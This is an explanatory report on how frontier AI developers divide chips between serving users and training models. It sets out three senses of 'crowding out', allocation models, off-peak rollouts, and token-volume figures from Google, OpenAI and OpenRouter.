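# Inference demand and the compute left for training frontier AI models

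## What competes for an AI developer's chips

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, do almost all of their work on specialised processors called AI chips. They use these chips for two broad purposes, training and inference. In training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In inference, the developer runs the finished model to answer requests. Inference for users outside the company is called serving. Both training and inference use compute, meaning processing capacity and its use over time. Demand for inference rose steeply from 2025 on, and some developers began to limit how much their customers could use. This raised the question of whether serving today's users takes compute away from training the next model.

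The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that at the end of 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, about 1.2 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes the conversion, which compares chips by how many 8-bit operations per second they can perform in theory (1,979 trillion for the H100). It leaves out memory speed, which matters a good deal for serving models. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP, or arithmetic operations.

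### The uses of compute

Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its IPO prospectus, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least six uses draw on compute shared in this way.

The best-known use of an AI developer's chips is the final training run, which produces the model that the company releases. It starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection, and continues with post-training, which shapes the result into a useful assistant. Developers also run experiments before the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, include in this category test runs at various scales, the generation of synthetic training data, and the training of models that are never released.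 Epoch AI notes that the industry calls the runs that prepare for a final one "derisking runs".

Reinforcement learning, a growing part of post-training, is a third use. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, called rollouts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. A fourth use is by the company's own staff, who run its models to write code or analyse results.

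The remaining two are serving paying customers and serving free users. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that many paying customers are charged by the amount of text they process, while individuals can take a fixed monthly subscription. Free users pay neither charge, but they use the same chips.

Development compute here means the compute used to build models: final runs, rollouts, other experiments, data generation and unreleased models. Companies usually call it R&D compute. The serving share is the part of a developer's compute, measured in dollars or chip-hours, that goes to serving. Internal use, meaning employees' use of existing models, doesn't fit neatly into either category. Tom's Hardware could only estimate it together with training and research, so when that combined figure grows, outsiders cannot tell whether more compute went to new models or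 to internal use.

### Why a longer answer costs more

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units roughly the size of a short word or part of one. It writes them one at a time, and *History Rhymes* (2025), a paper on the efficiency of reinforcement learning, notes that each generated token requires a full pass through the model. A common approximation is two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would therefore need about 6 × 10^13 FLOP to write a 300-token answer.

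Suppose the same model first writes a reasoning trace, the intermediate text in which it works through the problem before answering. A trace of 10,000 tokens raises the compute needed for that answer about 34-fold, even if the user never sees the trace. Agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by repeatedly calling themselves and outside tools, need even more. Fifty steps of 2,000 tokens each take more than 300 times as much compute as the short answer, not counting what the agent reads along the way (files, search results, its own earlier output). Demand for inference can therefore multiply even if the number of users stays flat.

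Training on a token takes more compute than generating one, because the developer must also calculate how to change each parameter. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* puts the ratio at about three to one.

### How far chips can move between uses

Users and researchers compete for chips only if the same chips can do both jobs. In a large training run, each chip handles part of the model or the data, and all of them exchange results at every step, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole run. The developer needs many fast, closely linked chips, normally at one site, for weeks or months without interruption. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s, and used 32,000 for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, according to Epoch AI.

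Serving can be split into much smaller pieces than training, because a complete copy of a model fits on a modest number of chips and the copies don't need to communicate with one another. *OrchestrRL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement-learning systems, describes an experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model on 72 Nvidia chips. Thirty-two of the chips formed one training cluster, and the other 40 ran as five separate groups of eight, each generating text from its own copy of the model. A developer can spread such groups over many data centres, but it must respond quickly, because users are waiting, and have enough capacity for the busiest hours of the day.

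Training and generating text also strain different parts of a chip. Training depends on raw arithmetic, while generating text depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. This is because the chip must fetch the model's parameters again for each new token. *RollArt* (2025) compared two Nvidia chips at equal cost, the H800, which is stronger in arithmetic, and the H20, which is stronger in bandwidth. On tasks that were mostly reading, the H800s took 0.53 times as long as the H20s. On tasks that were mostly writing, the H20s took 0.49 to 0.79 times as long as the H800s. Either chip can do both kinds of work, but using the less suitable one can double the time.

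Mixing chip generations is a bigger obstacle for training than for inference. Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis built by Elon Musk's xAI, holds about 200,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips and 30,000 of its newer Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware, drawing on a report by the financial firm Mirae Asset, said this mixture was poorly suited to training and that xAI had moved its core training to the newer Colossus 2, while Anthropic used Colossus 1 for inference. The account is second-hand, but it is consistent with how the two workloads run. Chips training a model in lockstep have to wait for the slowest among them, whereas separate copies of a finished model can run at different speeds.

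Chips therefore move more easily from training to serving than from serving to training. A developer facing a surge of users can load copies of its model onto a training cluster, but it cannot assemble a training cluster from serving chips in a dozen cities. Serving chips that are idle only at night don't help a training run that must continue for months, though they could suit small experiments, which a developer can stop and restart. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on three families of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs) and says it matches workloads to the chips that suit them best, so part of its fleet may already be used more for one purpose than the other.

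Rollouts are part of training, but the chips that produce them do the same work as chips that answer customers. They also take up most of the time in reinforcement learning. In *History Rhymes*, with responses capped at about 16,000 tokens, rollouts accounted for 91% of the processing time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. Those percentages somewhat overstate rollouts' share of the computation, since many chips sat idle until the longest response in a batch was complete.

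Newer systems split reinforcement learning between two pools of chips. In the design that *AReaL-Hex* (2025) builds on, one pool generates rollouts continuously while the other updates the model, and the pools can use different kinds of chip. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) adds that a single job can outgrow the usable capacity of one cluster, which is another reason to split it. The drawback is that some rollouts come from a slightly outdated version of the model. These papers show what is technically possible, and frontier developers may arrange their own rollouts differently. Where a developer does work this way, chips could move between serving and the rollout pool more easily than between serving and any other part of training.

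Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud platforms, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's models. Epoch AI notes that the developer may lack operational control over the chips serving these customers and so be unable to reassign them to research. It estimates that Microsoft's serving of OpenAI models may require up to roughly 25% as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet, and that partner-hosted serving made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. Anthropic's figure may have grown since then, as the research firm SemiAnalysis attributes a rise in the profit margins of Amazon's cloud business in early 2026 mainly to customers' spending on Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models. Anthropic pays for the compute behind these partner sales, whereas OpenAI, at least before 2026, did not, so the two companies' serving shares are not fully comparable.

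Lead times also limit how quickly a developer can adjust its compute. Anthropic links its recent results to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and its stock of compute "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", according to the prospectus quoted by Tom's Hardware. If requests surge unexpectedly, such a company can take chips from development, turn users away, or rent more capacity at short notice. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at a significantly higher cost than comparable capacity under its long contracts, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A buyer willing to pay can therefore get more compute even within a few months.

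### Three senses of crowding out

Economists speak of crowding out when one use of a resource displaces another. For AI compute, the phrase can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others. Let C be a developer's total compute in some period, S the compute used for serving, and D the compute used for development. Ignoring internal use and idle chips, D = C − S.

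Absolute crowding out means that the compute for training, D, falls from one period to the next while serving grows. A drop in development chip-hours would confirm it if serving used the difference, and a rise would refute it. Spending is weaker evidence because the price of a chip-hour changes, and annual totals can hide a drop in a single quarter.

Share crowding out means that training gets a smaller fraction of total compute, so D/C falls, whether or not D itself grows. A rising serving share confirms it, and a steady or falling one refutes it. At OpenAI in 2025, training lost share but still gained compute. Epoch AI estimates that development's share of the company's compute fell to about half that year, while the fleet more than quadrupled, from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. Half of the new fleet is about 850,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the entire old fleet.

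Counterfactual crowding out means that training gets less than it would have had if demand from users had not risen. This is the sense that matters most for the pace of AI development, and also the hardest to observe. Write C*, S* and D* for what the three quantities would have been without the extra demand. Then

D − D* = (C − C*) − (S − S*).

In this sense, extra inference demand crowds out training if and only if it adds more to the chips used for serving customers than to the developer's total. It does add to the total, because the developer can buy chips with customers' payments and growing sales attract investors. In the invented figures below, the same observed history fits opposite conclusions about whether demand crowds out training.

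| Case | Fleet (C) | Serving (S) | Development (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Year 2, as observed | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Year 2 without extra demand, if most of the new chips were already on order | 250 | 40 | 210 |
| Year 2 without extra demand, if users' payments funded most of the new chips | 120 | 40 | 80 |

Compared with what it would otherwise have had, development got 60 fewer units in the third row because of the extra demand, and 70 more in the fourth. The effect may also depend on the period. A surge in demand is more likely to hurt training over a few months, when the fleet is nearly fixed, than over several years, when the developer has time to buy chips with the added revenue.

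There is no published figure for D*, so the evidence has to be indirect. If a developer postponed a planned run or cut its researchers' allocation because customers needed the chips, that would nearly confirm counterfactual crowding out, at least in the short run. It would count against crowding out if a developer turned customers away while its research allocation stayed on plan, or if it met the surge in demand entirely with newly rented chips, unless the cost of renting them came out of the research budget. Limits on users are therefore ambiguous evidence, because they show that compute is scarce but fall on users first.

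### All development compute, or the final run

Discussions of crowding out often combine two claims. The first is that serving limits total development compute, and the second is that it limits the final training run and therefore the size of the next model. Either claim can be true without the other.

Final runs made up a minority of development spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined. A developer short of compute could therefore protect its next final run by cutting experiments, but it would then know less about how to conduct that run. OpenAI probably did the reverse with GPT-5, released in 2025. GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more compute to develop once experiments are included, because OpenAI's development spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion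 in 2025.

The two claims also need different evidence. Compute for development as a whole is the sum of chip-hours across all sites, so a thousand scattered chips count as much as a thousand linked ones. A final run, at least its pre-training, depends on the largest block of linked, similar chips that the developer can set aside for months. Serving could use most of a fleet without touching that block, or use little but occupy the only site big enough for the run. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, stated in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while selling Anthropic access to capacity across both Colossus sites (reproduced in Willison, 2026). One site can evidently hold a large training run and an outside customer at once, but the passage does not show whether Grok 5 would have had more chips without the customer.

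## Theory: how a developer divides compute between serving and training

With lead times like Anthropic's, a developer's fleet of chips is close to fixed for the year ahead, and the developer has to divide it between serving and training. The developer gains most when the last unit of compute is worth the same in both uses. If one more chip would earn more by serving customers than by training the next model, the developer should move chips from training to serving until the two values are equal.

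### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses s of them for serving and t for training, so s + t = 100. Let the value it gets from them be

a·ln(s) + b·ln(t),

where ln is the natural logarithm, a stands for the strength of demand from users and b for the worth of better models. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, because each doubling of compute adds the same amount of value. One more unit is worth a/s in serving and b/t in training. Setting these equal gives s = 100a/(a + b), and training gets the rest. The table keeps b at 2 throughout, and all its numbers are invented.

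| Situation | a | Supply | Serving | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| Demand doubles, supply stays fixed | 2 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Demand doubles, supply triples | 2 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Demand stays flat, supply triples | 1 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Demand stays flat, supply doubles | 1 | 200 | 67 | 133 |

When demand doubles and the fleet cannot grow, training drops from 67 units to 50. This is crowding out in all three senses.

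If supply triples as well, training rises to 150 units, so there is no absolute crowding out. There is still share crowding out, because training's share falls from two-thirds of the fleet to half. Counterfactual crowding out depends on how many chips the developer would have had without the extra demand. If the fleet would have tripled anyway, training would have received 200 units, so the extra demand reduced it by 50. If the fleet would only have doubled without the extra users' money, training would have received 133 units, so the extra demand raised it by 17.

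Because training's share falls from two-thirds to a half, the fleet must be a third larger than it would have been without the surge for training compute to stay the same. A developer with 300 units therefore gained training compute from the surge if it would otherwise have had fewer than 225.

### How much depends on the formula

The logarithm is convenient because it makes the split depend only on a and b, not on fleet size. Other assumptions give quite different answers. If the developer can sell any amount of serving at a constant price, so that value is a·s + b·ln(t), training gets b/a units and every additional chip goes to serving. Doubling demand then halves training compute. At the other extreme, users want a fixed number of tokens, and training gets whatever compute is left over.

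Replacing the logarithms with square roots is a milder change, but it is enough to reverse the conclusion. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses square roots in its baseline model of a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Halving the compute for capability research then slows that research to about 71% of its former pace. With square roots in the example above, training starts at 80 units out of 100 and falls to 50 when demand doubles. For training to break even, the fleet must be 60% larger than it would have been, rather than a third larger. In the case where supply would only have doubled without the extra users, training gets 150 units instead of 160, so the extra demand reduces training compute. Nobody outside the companies knows which curve is more accurate.

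The example also holds b fixed while a doubles, which is questionable. A better model improves every answer it gives, so its worth should grow with the number of answers. If b doubled along with a, the split would not change. Gan accounts for part of this, because customers in his model value the quality of the AI model as well as the capacity to run it, so slowing research leaves them worse off later.

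Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sketched a rougher model on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. A developer spends $100 billion a year on compute, using half to serve customers and half for training. The customers pay $150 billion, so the developer makes $50 billion in profit. The developer buys the compute before it knows what demand will be, and demand then determines the split. If demand exceeds the forecast, research "gets squeezed" and profits rise. If demand falls short, research gets more than half of the compute and the company may lose money. Amodei expects developers to plan for a training share somewhere in the middle, because the returns to research compute are roughly logarithmic and a company that served nobody could not pay for next year's chips.

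His colleague Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said in an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment* that the company keeps a minimum level of compute for model development, even when this makes it harder to serve customers. In the worked example, a minimum of 60 units would stop training from falling to 50 and leave 40 for users. The developer would then have to raise prices or limit usage, so rationing can be a sign that it is protecting its training compute.

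### Training longer to serve more cheaply

A developer can also change how much compute each answer takes by changing how it designs and trains the model. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) surveys the techniques available before reasoning models existed. One is pruning, in which the developer removes parameters from a finished model so that it takes less compute to run. Another is repeated sampling, in which a model attempts a problem many times and a checker picks out a correct attempt. Villalobos and Atkinson found that when answers are easy to check, as with code that can be tested, repeated sampling could reduce the training compute needed by up to a factor of a thousand, but with up to a million times more inference compute. As a rule of thumb, they estimated that a typical technique reduces either training or inference compute by about a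 factor of ten and increases the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out the trade-off for model size. They started from a formula in DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, which predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the remaining constants to experiments. The Chinchilla study looked for the lowest loss that a given training budget could buy, and its answer is usually summarised as 20 training tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues instead held the loss fixed and looked for the smallest lifetime compute,

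6·N·D_train + 2·N·D_inf,

where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process for users. A smaller N makes both terms cheaper per token, but a smaller model needs more training data to reach the same loss.

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" calculates that a developer that wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects users to need 2 trillion tokens would save 17% of lifetime compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. At the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28%. Training that model takes about 29% more compute than the Chinchilla design (13.6/30 × 2.84 ≈ 1.29). So a developer that expects heavy demand can reduce its total compute by using more for the final training run of a smaller model.

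To check whether small models keep improving with more data, the team trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling, but more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary training runs predict, so the calculated savings are probably somewhat too high. The method also requires the developer to know demand before training the model.

In 2024 Ege Erdil of Epoch AI used the same kind of trade-off to derive the overall split. Suppose a developer can give up β factors of ten in training compute by adding α factors of ten in inference compute, with no change in quality. Starting from training compute T and inference compute I, every point of equal quality has a total cost of

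10^(−βx)·T + 10^(αx)·I

for some x. If the starting point is already the cheapest, the slope at x = 0 must be zero, which gives αI = βT. Training should therefore get α/(α + β) of the compute. With a one-for-one exchange, the two halves are equal. A developer spending 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could move to 10 and 10, and cut its total from 101 to 20 without users noticing. The result is fairly forgiving, too. If one factor of ten in training replaces two in inference, training still gets only two-thirds, and a tenfold imbalance would need an exchange rate of ten to one.

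Erdil's formula and the worked example give opposite results because they make different assumptions about how demand affects the value of training. In the formula, additional requests make training more valuable because they all benefit from a better model, whereas in the worked example they make only serving more valuable. With a one-for-one exchange between training and inference compute and a fixed fleet, doubling the number of requests leaves the formula's best split at half and half, and each request gets half as much inference compute as before. If the developer can expand the fleet and wants to keep quality constant, it should raise training and serving compute by about 41% each (a factor of √2), which takes a little less total compute than doubling serving alone.

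Timing weakens the implication because a released model's training compute is already spent, so an unexpected change in demand affects only inference compute until the next model arrives. Erdil pointed out that developers cannot foresee demand perfectly and that the known trade-offs between training and inference compute might hold only over a limited range. In 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu, also of Epoch AI, wrote that this range is often a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns beyond it.

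Estimates of the actual split differ too much to test the parity result. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an estimate that training used about 40% of compute in 2024, and contrasts it with the 90% that *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes for that year.

### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

The earlier tradeoff between training and inference compute seems to hold for reasoning models too. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A model trained with a tenth as much compute as another needed 1.6 million inference tokens to match a score the other reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, although MIRI gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be about 25 times. Both figures fall within the range from 2023.

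In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord summarised earlier work as showing that using ten times as much compute for inference often improves performance as much as using three to ten times as much for pre-training. With this range, Erdil's formula allocates between half and two-thirds of the compute to training.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds repeated sampling to the Chinchilla formula through a further term, G/k^γ, for a model that makes k attempts at each problem. The training budget is 6ND and the inference budget is 2Nk, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a model half the size can make twice as many attempts on the same inference budget. The best designs were far smaller than Chinchilla's and used far more training data per parameter.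 In one test with equal budgets, a model of 37 million parameters, with enough compute for about 27 attempts, solved 49.9% of the problems in a word-prediction task, while a Chinchilla-style model of 455 million parameters, with enough for about two, solved 27.3%.

All the models in these experiments had fewer than a billion parameters. The scoring was also generous, since it counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, whereas a user has to find out which attempt was right. Roberts and colleagues fixed the training and inference budgets separately, so their results concern the shape of the model and don't show how much compute training and inference should each get.

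*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a law covering model size, pre-training tokens and reinforcement learning compute. The law predicts that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget, and it keeps pre-training data close to Chinchilla's recommendation. Its data recommendation differs from that of Roberts and colleagues mostly because it optimizes the result of a training budget without counting the compute later used to serve the model. If the prediction about reinforcement learning holds at frontier scale, a growing share of development compute will go to rollouts, which resemble serving and can use the same chips.

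On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, considered how to divide compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving. He argued that each should get about a third, because when one cost falls as another rises, their sum tends to be smallest where they are roughly equal. He then guessed that one frontier model processes 50 million tokens a second for two months before its successor replaces it, or roughly 200 trillion in total. If pre-training used about as many tokens, a model with 100 billion active parameters would be trained on about 100 times the 2 trillion that Chinchilla recommends.

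Pope stressed that this was guesswork. He accepted that a split of half for serving and a quarter each for the other two would be just as defensible. The tokens-per-second figure is also his own rough estimate. He noted that a model may turn out too weak to release. A developer that accounts for this risk should expect less serving per training run, and so use less compute on each run.

### Rollouts on idle serving chips

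If a serving chip would otherwise sit idle outside peak hours, any useful training work it does is a gain. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, wrote in early 2025 that it used all its machines to serve users by day and moved some of them to research and training at night, according to the text reprinted by Atlas Cloud.

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the same idea at a finer scale in *ROSE*. In a 24-hour record of requests to a Microsoft service, the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average load. A fleet just large enough for that minute would be about 41% idle on average. When the researchers replayed a different day of real traffic on eight Nvidia H800 chips, the chips used only 18.9% of their computing capacity.

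Moving whole chips between serving and training did not work well, because reloading a model takes tens of seconds and traffic can surge within a second. Gao and colleagues instead kept two models on each chip, one for customers and one for rollouts, and gave customers priority. Training throughput rose to 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems with a fixed set of chips, and response times for customers stayed within their targets.

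Those gains come from small tests, with models of 8 and 32 billion parameters and at most 64 serving chips. A much larger model would be harder to fit alongside the one serving customers. *ModelLess* (2026) points out that a second model takes up memory that the serving system needs for users' long conversations and documents. Its design instead gives whole chips to training and takes seconds to return them when customers need them.

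Distance also adds delay, because the rollout model changes after every training step and the new parameters have to reach the serving site. Gao and colleagues measured transfers of up to 145 seconds even over a fast link. They cut this to under 20 seconds over a much slower link by sending only the parameters that had changed. Extra rollouts help only as far as the training cluster can use them. *RLBoost* (2025), which runs rollouts on chips that their owner can reclaim at any time, still has to handle idle training chips when too few rollout machines are available.

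The bigger doubt is whether a developer short of compute has much idle capacity. The 18.9% utilisation figure is for eight chips with plenty of spare capacity. A company that turns customers away at busy times will have its chips full for more of the day, and it could sell the quiet hours to customers who don't mind waiting. Agents that work through the night would use more of that time. A developer is therefore likely to have the least off-peak capacity when it most needs compute for training.

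### Users' payments as a source of chips

Revenue from serving also pays for chips that the developer would not otherwise have. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that a megawatt of compute costs roughly $10–15 million, while Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. Amodei gives a similar cost of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt. At those rates, each megawatt of serving would cover its own cost and that of another two to four megawatts. Patel contrasted this with the GPT-4 era, when, he said, OpenAI lost money on serving, so more users meant less money for training.

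The $50 million is a peak figure, and it must also cover salaries and other costs. The company doesn't have to spend the remainder on training. Amodei argued that raising research from 50% to 70% of a $100 billion compute budget would make the model only about 1.4 times bigger, and that the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving or on hiring engineers.

The supply of chips also limits how much compute a developer can buy. Amodei put the industry's growth in compute at roughly threefold a year, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so the tripling in the worked example is a little optimistic. If chipmakers are already producing all they can, a developer with more revenue gets its chips by outbidding others, which increases its own training compute but may not increase the industry's total.

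Uncertainty about demand weakens the feedback further. Amodei said that a company that buys compute for a boom that arrives a year late could go bankrupt, and Fortune (2026) reported this as the reason for Anthropic's relatively cautious spending. Buying too little is less dangerous, since the company stays profitable while its researchers have too little compute. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that this amounts to systematic underinvestment, but Amodei rejected that and blamed the difficulty of forecasting. Still, if buying too much can bankrupt a company and buying too little only slows its research, a cautious company has good reason to buy somewhat less than it expects to need. It will then run short more often than it has chips to spare.

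Even when the feedback works, it is delayed. Suppose demand in the worked example doubles a year before the new chips arrive. Training gets 50 units instead of 67 in the first year, and 150 in the second instead of the 133 it would have had if supply had only doubled. Training's total over the two years is unchanged, but 17 units arrive a year late.

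## Token counts and capacity models: has demand outgrown supply?

Inference demand, which the worked example treated as a single number, consists of requests, and the average request is several times longer than in early 2024. Serving competes with training for chips when users want more tokens at current prices than the chips set aside for serving can produce. Outsiders can estimate both quantities only roughly.

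### Tokens per request

The largest public sample of requests comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenRouter records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average input grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and the average output from about 150 tokens to about 400. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the average output as 800 tokens and cites this study, but the study reports about 400.

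Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the longer outputs mostly to reasoning traces. By November 2025, reasoning models handled more than half of all tokens on OpenRouter, up from almost none at the start of the year. Input grew mainly because of programming. Programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens while other requests stayed short, and programming's share of all tokens rose from about 11% to more than half during 2025.

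An average output of 400 tokens looks small next to the 10,000-token reasoning trace in the earlier example. One explanation is that agents divide their work into many short calls. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) presents logs of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each developer request led to an average of about nine model calls, and half of all calls produced 214 tokens or fewer.

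Reasoning still made up much of that output. Codex reports reasoning tokens separately, and they were 36.8 million of its 90.1 million output tokens, or 41%. If the rest of the output would have been the same without them, reasoning made Codex's output about 1.7 times as long.

The logs contain 54.9 billion input tokens and 187 million output tokens, a ratio of nearly 300 to one. Each call resends the session's history to the model, including the files it has opened and the results of its commands, so the average call had about 154,000 input tokens. That is six times the 25,000 that Epoch AI takes as typical of agentic coding, based on OpenRouter's data and tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

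These averages depend heavily on a few very long tasks. The median request in the logs needed only about two calls, but one in a hundred needed more than 86. Agents that do work other than coding also make many calls per request. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran ten kinds of agent, including web-browsing and research agents, and found that 4,641 requests led to 64,924 model calls, an average of 14 each. In half of the applications, the tools took up at least as much of the running time as the model did. An agent that works for an hour may therefore use an AI chip for much less than an hour.

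### What caching saves

If an agent makes 50 calls in a session, each with 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the session uses 1.25 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. That is roughly 200 times the input and 125 times the output of an average OpenRouter request. The developers in Zhu and colleagues' logs used a similar amount of input, averaging about 1.4 million tokens per request, but got fewer than 5,000 output tokens.

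Most of that input is text that the model has already processed. When a language model reads a token, it calculates numbers, called keys and values, that it uses when writing later tokens. The server can store these numbers in a KV cache. If the next call begins with the same text, the model loads the stored numbers and processes only the new part. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache. *TokTier* (2026) cites a similar figure, 94.2%, for a public record of a coding agent working without a human.

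If 95% of the input in the 50-call session comes from the cache, the model has to process 62,500 input tokens instead of 1.25 million. For the earlier hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, the whole session then takes about 2.3 × 10^16 FLOP, compared with 2.6 × 10^17 without caching, a reduction of more than 90%. These figures exclude the additional work of relating each token to the ones before it.

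The customer's bill falls by less. At the prices that Zhu and colleagues list for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a million tokens cost $5 as new input, $0.50 as cached input and $30 as output. The session costs $7.75 without caching and $2.41 with it, a saving of 69%. Prices aren't costs, but providers have a technical reason to charge something for cached input. The server has to keep the stored numbers, and a chip must fetch them from memory again for every token it writes. In the logs, cached input accounted for 59.5% of the estimated bill and output for 11.2%.

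Caching also fails more often after a person replies. After a message from the user, 84.4% of the input came from the cache, compared with 97.5% after a tool returned a result. Servers delete stored numbers after a while to make room, and a developer who stops to read the agent's answer may reply after they have been deleted. Zhu and colleagues calculated that these misses made the models process 3.8 times as many tokens as the new text alone required. Storing the numbers for longer would reduce computation but use more memory.

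### How many tokens the companies process

Google has published the longest series of totals. In *I/O 2026*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), put the monthly number of tokens across its products at 9.7 trillion in May 2024, about 480 trillion a year later and more than 3,200 trillion in May 2026. At the latest rate, Google processes about as many tokens in a day as the entire OpenRouter study covers. *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* (Tunguz, 2025) quotes a July 2025 announcement that put the monthly total at 980 trillion.

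Google also reports traffic through its model APIs, which let other companies' software send requests to its models. This traffic rose from seven billion tokens a minute in October 2025 (Alphabet, *2025 Q3 Earnings Call*, 2025) to 22 billion by July 2026 (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026) and nearly 32 billion by October (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). OpenAI's API traffic rose from six billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times as *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. The research group Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, according to Epoch AI.

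The table converts these figures to tokens per second. The totals very likely combine input and output.

| Source of traffic | Date | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2024 | 3.7 million |
| Google, all products | May 2025 | 180 million |
| Google, all products | July 2025 | 370 million |
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 1.2 billion |
| Google, model APIs | October 2025 | 120 million |
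| Google, model APIs | July 2026 | 370 million |
| Google, model APIs | October 2026 | 530 million |
| OpenAI, API | October 2025 | 100 million |
| OpenAI, API | March 2026 | 250 million |
| All providers, estimate | cited May 2026 | 5 billion |

Growth at Google has slowed. Its token total rose almost fiftyfold in the year to May 2025 and about sevenfold in the following year. Much of the sevenfold rise came in the first two months, when the total doubled. From July 2025 to May 2026 it grew at a rate of about fourfold a year. Google's API traffic grew about 4.5-fold in the year to October 2026. OpenAI's API traffic grew faster, by a factor of 2.5 in about half a year. That pace would amount to at least sixfold growth over a full year, but no later count of the same kind is available.

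The slowdown could reflect a shortage of chips as much as a lack of interest, because all these figures count only the tokens that companies served and leave out requests that customers would have made if they had been allowed to. Pichai said in July 2026 that Google was still "supply constrained". In *Sundar Pichai*, an interview with Kantrowitz, he said the same of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest flagship model. Argon processed almost 25 trillion tokens in its first 72 hours, about three times as many as Gemini 3 had. That is about 96 million tokens a second, roughly twice Reiner Pope's guess for a single frontier model, and customers wanted more than Google could serve.

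A small group of users accounts for much of the traffic. Understanding AI (2026) reports that in July 2026 Codex accounted for 63.3% of the tokens used by OpenAI's enterprise users, although only 17.3% of those users used it. Among individual users, only 0.7% used Codex, but it accounted for 16.5% of the group's tokens. The average individual Codex user therefore used about 28 times as many tokens on Codex as the average individual user did on everything else. Demand can rise steeply if another few percent of ChatGPT's users start using an agent.

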